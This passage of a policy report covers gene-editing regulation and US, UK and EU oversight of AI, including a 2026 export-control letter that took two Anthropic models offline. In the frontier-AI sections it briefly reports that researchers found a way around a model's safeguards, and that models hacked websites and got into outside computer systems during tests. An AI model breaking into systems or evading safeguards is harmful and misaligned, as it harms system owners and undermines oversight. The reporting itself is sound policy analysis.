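The European Community had the same advice from the OECD's experts but chose to legislate. In 1990 it adopted two directives on genetically modified organisms, one for work in laboratories and factories and one for release into the environment. Denmark already had its own gene law and Germany was passing one, so common rules also served to keep the internal market together.

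These laws deliberately based regulation on the process used to make an organism. An organism counts as genetically modified, and needs authorisation before release or sale, if someone has altered its DNA in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. The directive exempted mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful mutants.

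Lawmakers replaced the release directive in 2001, mostly to tighten it, and in 2015 they let member states ban cultivation on their own territory. Both changes kept the definition. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the exemption for mutagenesis covered only older methods with a long safety record, which left out gene editing. Wheat with one precise edit therefore needed authorisation before sale, even though wheat with thousands of random mutations from radiation did not. In the United States, the edited mushroom had needed no review. The American result came from a 1987 definition and the European one from a 1990 definition, and neither depended on how risky the plant was.

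The European Commission published a study in 2021 and a proposal in July 2023, and Parliament and the member states adopted the new regulation on 17 June 2026. It will apply from 17 July 2028. It creates two categories of plants made with what the EU calls new genomic techniques:

- Category 1 covers plants with changes that conventional breeding could have produced, and no more than 20 of them, as Davies (2026), in *EU passes gene editing regulation*, reports. Officials check that a plant qualifies, and it then escapes most of the older law. Seed bags need a label but food does not.
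- Category 2 covers the rest, which stay under the older rules, including risk assessment and authorisation.

A plant that tolerates herbicides or makes a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the edit, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. Parliament's environment committee presented the change as a move towards judging plants by their genetic make-up and "not how they were made", which is roughly what the White House had promised in 1986. But edited farm animals and microbes still have no regulatory route of their own, according to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026).

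### Lock-in with and without a statute

The European and American frameworks both lasted for decades, so the absence of a dedicated law cannot explain why the American one lasted. Surprisingly, the American framework was harder to change, even though repurposing existing law was supposed to be easier to reverse. Europe adopted a new regulation eight years after the court ruling. The US Agriculture Department began its revision in 2004 and, nearly 23 years later, is working under a regulatory trigger from 1987.

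The delay arose partly because an agency has to give reasons for its decisions, whereas a legislature can change its mind because the votes have changed. APHIS had to persuade a judge, with a record that included its own earlier criticisms of the policy it was defending. Party conflict, which kept the broadband rules changing, does little to explain the delay, because the Trump and Biden administrations both wanted to modernise biotechnology rules.

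The Coordinated Framework as a whole is not locked in by the strict definition, because the firms it regulates would mostly choose it again. The plant-pest trigger comes much closer to lock-in. The agency, its auditors, the seed companies and the groups that sued all wanted something else, but the companies wanted exemptions and the groups wanted wider review. The old rule survived as everyone's second or third choice, which is a weaker mechanism than the rising switching costs that Pierson describes.

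The comparison is weaker evidence of how the choice between existing and dedicated law affects the strictness of regulation. American farmers plant engineered varieties on more than nine-tenths of their maize and soybean land, while the EU allows only one engineered maize to be grown. But European consumers and several governments strongly opposed these crops in the late 1990s, and they would probably have found a way to block them under existing laws too.

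England left the EU with the same dedicated law but loosened it sooner. Parliament passed the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act in 2023, and a simpler route for gene-edited plants opened in November 2025, more than two and a half years before the EU's will. A British government with a majority needs far fewer people to agree to a change than the EU does. England's faster change suggests that the number of people who can block a change matters more than whether the original rule was a statute or an agency's reading of one.

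## AI under consumer and sectoral regulators

The first American response to generative AI changed no law, so it needed no vote. On 25 April 2023 the FTC, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees lenders, said in a joint statement that their existing powers covered automated systems just as they covered any other business practice. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, put it more bluntly: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Road-safety and medical regulators were already applying their existing powers to driverless cars and diagnostic software.

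Of the four agencies, the FTC polices deception and unfairness, while the other three relied mainly on bans on discrimination. Much of their concern was disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others without good reason. Most discrimination by models takes this form, since developers rarely write race or sex into them. In January 2025 the EEOC took its AI guidance off its website. In April President Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate impact to the extent the law allowed, but the deception cases continued.

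### What the FTC has done

Most of the FTC's AI cases are about advertising. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000 under an order that became final in January 2025. Khan's successor, Andrew Ferguson, has kept bringing such cases. In 2025 the agency settled with Workado, which claimed that its detector of AI-written text was 98 per cent accurate, though it was right only 53 per cent of the time on general writing. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000 for misleading customers about an "Active Listening" AI marketing service. Officials can bring these cases without a theory of AI, because they only have to compare what a company promised with what it sold.

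The case against Rytr, which sold a writing assistant that could produce customer reviews, was harder. The FTC's September 2024 complaint alleged that the tool added details to reviews that the user had never typed in, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr had not published any reviews itself, but the Democratic majority thought it had given others the means to deceive, and the order barred it from selling any review-writing service. Ferguson and the other Republican commissioner dissented, objecting that a tool is not illegal just because some customers might misuse it.

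The FTC's order against Rytr lasted a year. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan asked the FTC to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025, with no Democrats left on the commission, the agency reopened the Rytr order and set it aside. A rule the commissioners adopted unanimously in August 2024 still banned fake reviews, including AI-written ones.

The FTC's most distinctive AI remedy, ordering companies to delete models trained on data they should not have had, came from its privacy work. Deleting only the data would let a company keep what it gained from using it. In 2021 the agency made Everalbum, a photo-storage app, delete the facial-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. It imposed similar terms on WW (formerly Weight Watchers) over a children's diet app, and in 2023 on the camera company Ring and the school platform Edmodo. All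 four companies settled, so no judge has ruled on the remedy in a contested case. Their models were also small. A developer cannot easily remove one source's influence from a large language model without retraining it, so the same order would be a far heavier penalty for a company like OpenAI.

### Rite Aid, from complaint to remedy

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. It built a database of tens of thousands of images of people it suspected of crimes. Many were low-quality images from security cameras or employees' phones. When the system matched a customer to the database, staff received an alert, often with instructions such as to follow the person or call the police. The system made thousands of false matches. In one five-day period it flagged the same person more than 900 times, in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles.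 Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

The FTC sued in December 2023 and filed a settlement with the complaint. It argued that the practice was unfair, so it had to cover the three parts of that test:

- Customers suffered substantial injury, because staff wrongly accused, searched or ejected them.
- They could not reasonably avoid it, because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and discouraged employees from mentioning it.
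- The benefits did not outweigh the harm. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and did not track how often it was wrong.

The complaint also alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black or Asian areas. The FTC could therefore address a discriminatory effect without using an anti-discrimination statute, which may matter more now that the other agencies have retreated.

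The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. The company had to delete the images and any models built from them, and tell outside firms that had received the images to delete them too. If it resumed using the technology, it would have to test the system beforehand and every year afterwards, and shut it down if it could not control the risks. The order was much more specific than the data-security order that LabMD defeated in court in 2018. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy when the order was made and paid no fine. It closed its last shops in October 2025, before the ban ran out.

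### From companion chatbots to safety incidents

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. SiliconANGLE's *FTC questions OpenAI, Meta and others over child protections in AI companions* (2025) lists Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Character Technologies, Snap and xAI. The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of its statute, which lets it collect information for a study without accusing anyone. Such studies can take years, but the agency can also use the answers in investigations (Claims Journal, 2025). States and families have moved faster. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases within 14 months, and a California law now lets users sue companion-chatbot companies.

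The FTC had been investigating OpenAI since 2023. It first demanded the company's advertisements and statements about accuracy, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. In 2026 it applied the same approach to incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites during tests. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

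The law limits what the FTC can do with these documents. The agency can bring a deception case if a company overstated its safeguards to customers. If a model breaks into a stranger's server, the company may not have misled any customer, and the FTC would have to argue that the break-in was an unfair practice that injured consumers. The Commerce Department is mainly responsible for testing models.

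### Finance, employment, housing and credit

In finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled in March 2024 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had falsely advertised how they used AI. They paid a combined $400,000 under final orders. In 2023, the SEC had also proposed a rule that would have required brokers and advisers to remove conflicts of interest from software that steers their customers. It withdrew that proposal in June 2025, after the change of administration, but the deception cases survived, as they did at the FTC.

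The EEOC's best-known AI case is against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company whose hiring software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000, under a five-year decree that runs until 2028. The case is a weak precedent for AI because the software applied age limits that somebody had set. A private lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, raises the harder question of whether a vendor is liable when its tool disadvantages older applicants without any such limit. The EEOC filed a brief supporting the applicant in 2024, and in May 2025 the judge let the age claims proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide.

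In housing, the Justice Department accused Meta of letting its algorithms decide who saw housing advertisements partly by race and sex. Under a 2022 settlement, Meta built a system that compares the people who saw an advertisement with those eligible to see it and adjusts the delivery. The two sides agreed on targets for the system in January 2023, and court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. In credit, Massachusetts has taken the lead. The student lender Earnest paid the state $2.5 million in July 2025 over claims that its underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly by using their college's default rate. Four months later, the federal consumer finance bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from its credit rules.

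### The order of 11 December 2025

Congress passed no general AI law in these years, but states passed their own. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against those he considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he had to work through existing agencies. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. The order itself named only Colorado's law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). He also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026).

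The FTC published a proposed policy statement on AI accuracy on 1 July 2026, more than three months late. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Companies market AI systems as accurate and useful, so customers expect the systems to aim for accuracy and usefulness. A developer that secretly steers its model towards some other aim is deceiving its customers, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Colorado makes developers liable for discriminatory results, which gives them a reason to steer their models in this way. On this view, Colorado's law conflicts with the federal ban on deception, and federal law takes precedence.

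The last step of that argument is weak. The FTC accepts that a clear and prominent disclosure can prevent the deception, so a company could obey both Colorado and the FTC by telling its users what it has done. The agency also argues, as a fallback, that such state laws obstruct the purpose of section 5, but section 5 has coexisted with the states' own consumer laws for decades. A policy statement binds nobody, and since *Loper Bright* judges would interpret the statute for themselves. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, also objected that the FTC had identified no deceived consumer and had ignored Supreme Court rulings on free speech. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argued that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Comments closed on 31 July, and the latest step listed in Digital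 Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) was processing them.

The Justice Department had more effect. On 9 April xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued to block Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024 and due to take effect in June. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended racial and sexual disparities while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. On 14 May Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The lawsuit probably hurried the change, but legislators had already been trying to amend or delay the act. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing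 Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that in October the state was still not enforcing it and its attorney general was about to hold a hearing on detailed rules.

Other states still introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). Minnesota banned AI "nudification" tools, which create realistic nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued again, and on 4 September a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to challenge it. xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). Only Congress could clearly override such laws. A House draft from June would do so temporarily, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

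### The United Kingdom: principles without a statute

The British government made reliance on existing regulators official policy. In a March 2023 white paper, ministers gave regulators five principles to apply in their own fields, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. They did not create an AI regulator or legally require existing regulators to follow the principles. In February 2024 they offered £10 million to build regulators' expertise and asked the main ones to publish their plans by the end of April. The Labour government elected that July promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the start of 2026.

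In January 2026, users of the social network X used its Grok chatbot to digitally undress real women and children in pictures. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act of 2023, which covers services where people share content. But Ofcom said it could not investigate the making of such images in Grok's separate app, because the act does not cover every kind of chatbot. Whether British law applied to an image therefore depended partly on where the user had made it, much as American plant law depended on where a grass's DNA came from. Ministers promised to close the gap, which principles alone could not do.

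### The European Union: a new law on an old template

The EU chose a dedicated statute, the AI Act, but modelled it on its product safety law for toys, lifts and machinery. Under that law, lawmakers set broad safety requirements and private standards bodies work out the technical details. The manufacturer checks its product against the standards, sometimes with an outside certifier, and puts a CE mark on it. National authorities can inspect the product once it is on sale. The AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, gives the manufacturer's role to the company that develops an AI system.

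Like other product law, the AI Act regulates systems mainly according to their intended purpose. It bans a few uses outright. It classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or serves a listed purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams or border control. A chatbot has no single purpose, and the Commission's 2021 draft contained few provisions suited to such systems. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, lawmakers added a separate chapter for general-purpose models that mostly abandons the product-law approach. American medical device law has the same difficulty with general chatbots.

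The template also fits physical safety better than rights. A standards committee has a stronger claim to decide how much weight a lift cable must hold than how much bias is acceptable in hiring. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that much of the real rule-making would happen in standards committees.

The committees then fell behind, which left companies without finished standards or a settled way to show that they complied. The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The EU had already postponed its stricter medical-device rules for a similar reason. Both laws copied a system that works only once private bodies are ready, so a dedicated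 statute can have the same weaknesses as the older law it was modelled on.

### Which categories are spreading

Deception law has spread furthest into new statutes. Colorado put both versions of its AI act inside its consumer protection law. In 2024 Utah barred companies from blaming a generative AI system for statements that break the state's consumer law. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes platforms remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-made ones. It treats a failure to do so as an unfair or deceptive practice that the FTC can punish. The federal act is weaker evidence of a carry-over from the AI cases, because Congress had already used the same approach for children's privacy in 1998.

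AI is increasingly treated as a product in disputes over injuries. In 2025 FTC Commissioner Mark Meador called chatbots "products like any other", in a statement quoted by TechYes. That May, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product-liability claims against the makers of Character.AI over her son's suicide. The EU has rewritten its product-liability law to cover software, and the new rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. These changes come more from courts and older liability law than from any agency's early decisions about AI.

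The term "high-risk" came from the EU's statute, so laws that copy it did not inherit it from an existing agency. Colorado adopted the term in 2024 for AI used in decisions about education, employment, financial services, health care and housing, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, uses "high-impact" instead. But Virginia's governor vetoed a high-risk bill in 2025, and Texas dropped the category from its own act. Colorado's replacement law is known as the ADMT Act, after "automated decision-making technology". Developers' duties may remain even without the "high-risk" label. According to Spencer Fane, the FTC maintains that the new version exposes developers to the same liability for discriminatory outcomes.

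The evidence is thinnest at the federal level. Congress has not passed a general AI statute, so nobody can yet compare one with agency practice from 2023 to 2026. The most specific remedies the FTC has developed are model deletion and the testing programme it ordered for Rite Aid. Unlike the privacy programmes it ordered, neither has a clear record of adoption outside the FTC's own orders.

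## Frontier AI: export-control law and the Commerce Department

The FTC mostly acts after a product has misled or harmed someone, and its cases take months. In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to take two of its newest models offline worldwide within hours. The department relied on a law Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign rivals. It had never used that law to cut off access to a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order disclaiming any intention to license AI models.

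### Export control and the "is informed" letter

Lasers, sensors, advanced chips and many other products have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls their export under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether a company needs a licence to send an item abroad depends on the item, the country and the buyer.

The regulations also cover "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. People can carry information out of the country without shipping anything, so the rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If a company in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a visiting Canadian engineer, it has made a "deemed export" to Canada.

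The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually widens its controls by publishing a rule. For certain dangerous uses, it can instead tell one company by private letter that a particular transaction now needs a licence. This "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before issuing broader public rules.

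### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. On 9 June it released a newer model in two versions. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work, and released Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, to the public.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The requirement also applied to Anthropic's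 own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. It complied under protest, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

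Company staff met officials almost daily over the next two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick for his legal basis and criteria, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access to Fable, sued on 23 June.

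On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but Fable stayed blocked. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable became available again the next day.

The June letters are vague about what Anthropic gave in return. The one of 26 June mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but does not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic listed its promises in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

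- Government evaluators get expanded early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- The company will quickly tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards, and show them its reports on misuse before publishing them.
- It will set aside staff and a "significant" amount of computing power for joint research.
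- It will work with the government and its competitors on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic had also trained a new filter to block the reported technique, and says the department's testers found its safeguards extremely strong. The government cannot enforce the published promises as it could an FTC consent order, and its only recourse is another letter from Commerce.

### Is using a model an export?

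Lutnick's letter cited two powers. One is a provision of the 2018 act that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The other is a regulation, section 744.22, that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

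Both powers depend on there being an export. A customer in Paris who uses Fable sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back, but the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud providers. BIS had treated this kind of remote use as outside its rules. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the bureau's website, saying that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that the House doubted BIS already had this power, although legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency has.

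*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain" and doubts that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Fable users never see the weights, architecture or source code. The essay concludes that if this means there was no release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreigners inside the United States.

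Commerce would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay answers that programmers can, with effort, work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules still exclude finished programs from deemed exports. The analogy is imperfect, since distillation is a common way to copy capabilities and reverse engineering a large program is slow. But distillation takes a very large number of queries, so it is a much better reason to limit bulk use by foreign laboratories than to ban every foreign customer.

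Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, was more willing to find a legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), published three days after the letter, he called the authority plausible and wrote that a model's answers might be controlled technology. If an answer contains information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, sending it to someone abroad looks much more like an ordinary export. This theory avoids the problem of "release" but fits the letter badly, because the letter named the two models, not any kind of answer. The government would also have to justify blocking every answer because a few might be dangerous. Whether it could depends on how well Anthropic's filters worked, which the two sides disputed.

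Controlling the weights would have been the simplest option legally, but it would have achieved little because it would have applied to foreign employees who handle the weights and not to ordinary users. The Biden administration had put some model weights on the control list in January 2025. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation.

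The second power, Section 744.22, concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner, including British and Canadian customers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

A judge would probably have sided with the challengers on remote use. After *Loper Bright*, the department's new view would have carried little weight, because it had published the opposite view for seventeen years. But the 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on public comment and judicial review, so a challenger has to show that the department acted entirely outside its statute or violated the Constitution. Commerce withdrew its order a week after Legion sued, which left the court with little to decide. In 1926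 the department lost its Zenith case over radio licences because the government prosecuted and a judge had to rule. In 2026 the only company that received the letter negotiated instead, and it had its models back in eighteen days.

### The voluntary route

Trump's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a separate, voluntary system. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government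 choose together. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Section 3 of the June order ends by saying that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reads this as a bar on licensing and describes the Fable letter as the regime that the order disclaimed. That is a fair criticism of the policy but a weaker legal argument, because the sentence says only that the order itself creates no licensing power. Section 5 adds that the order does not affect agencies' existing legal powers, which included the power over exports.

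The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. The June order had classified the test and the threshold but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast" it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the public therefore did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

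OpenAI had by then been through something similar. On 26 June, the day of Commerce's partial release of Mythos, it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for the limited launch, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release.

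### A licensing regime without rules

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the voluntary framework is voluntary "in name only". In his account, no single step amounted to licensing, but OpenAI had just seen the government take its main competitor's best models off the market. The timing supports this reading, but it cannot show how much the threat mattered, because OpenAI was already discussing its releases with officials and might have agreed anyway.

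Rozenshtein objects that the government had no standards and no process. A normal licensing law states what an applicant must show, who decides, how long the decision takes and how to appeal. The letter to Anthropic stated none of this. R Street is more worried that any later administration could use the same tool against a laboratory it disliked, without having to prove harm.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, defended the government's letter as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety, Rozenshtein reports. By Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both sides showed officials a serious weakness in the model, and Anthropic refused their request to fix it or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the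 company's "recklessness". Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that its own tests had found the same abilities in several older and weaker models, including competitors'.

Speed is the best argument for the letter. If the danger was as grave as Sacks described, a rule would have come months too late, and only a letter like this could have worked on a Friday evening. The outcome also fits this defence reasonably well, since Anthropic improved its filter and the government then lifted the order.

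Several facts count against it. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

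Outsiders cannot settle who was right about the weakness because the government did not publish its evidence, which is a large part of Rozenshtein's objection. The critics mostly do not object to the power itself, but want a law that says when and how the government can use it. Several bills before Congress attempt to write one. Only days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and Conner thinks another administration might have acted the same way. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser adds that officials had no proportionate remedy. A licence requirement can stop access, but it is a poor tool for ordering a company to repair one safeguard within a week.

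### The September accord

During the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had got into outside computer systems during tests. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The accord creates no legal duties, though it says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

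A few days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is one of its vice chairs. On 3 December the task force met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and they agreed on dates, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, carried by The Jerusalem Post.

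| What the accord asks for | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

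Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also write the minimum standards. The accord resembles Hoover's radio conferences, where officials got the industry to agree to things the law did not let them require, though Hoover had the added leverage of issuing licences. The accord may still have some legal effect, because a company that advertises its audits and then skips them would be making the kind of false promise the FTC has pursued since its GeoCities case.

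### The testing centre

Commerce also houses the government's main team for testing AI models, which has had three names in three years. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, shortly after an executive order on AI safety. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the successor to the National Bureau of Standards. Like that bureau in its work on car brakes, the institute had no power over companies. It wrote guidance and tested models with their developers' consent. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI promised it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not require it to publish its results and did not include every leading developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

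Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, but the institute remained. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the title, and directed it towards security risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and towards assessing foreign models. The testing agreements continued, and the centre's staff examined Fable's safeguards during the June dispute. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

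The centre's influence has not grown with its experience. The June order let the NSA decide which models are covered and gave the centre's parent institute only a consulting role. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official cited problems with coordination. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, in a story carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' version of the story (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

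The centre was always less independent than a multi-member commission, because the president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at will. The change still matters because the White House now both negotiates with the companies and oversees the people who test their models. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests affected a decision.

### What has already carried over

Six months is a short time to look for lasting effects. The June letter has had very few in law. No court upheld it, BIS has not turned it into a rule that binds other developers, and the advisory opinions it contradicted were still on the bureau's website at the end of June. Because "is informed" letters are private, outsiders can't easily know whether other developers have received one.

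Testing before release is now standard practice between the government and the largest laboratories, and it began before the letter. Anthropic's first promise of 30 June mostly expands its 2024 agreement, which dates from the testing centre's early years. That agreement has outlasted the order that led to the centre's creation, so it is the stronger example of a carry-over, although it has never had the force of law.

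The "trusted partner" category has a clearer history, beginning in April, when Anthropic chose to release Mythos to selected partners. The June order then formally placed trusted partners between the government's review and wider release. Lutnick used the same category in his letter of 26 June to decide who could have Mythos 5 without a licence, and OpenAI used it that day for GPT-5.6. A company's precaution had become part of federal practice in less than three months. Officials might have adopted staged release anyway, since security researchers have long warned software makers before publishing flaws in their products. But the government now has a say in who gets early access, and firms on the trusted-partner list have a commercial reason to want it to continue.

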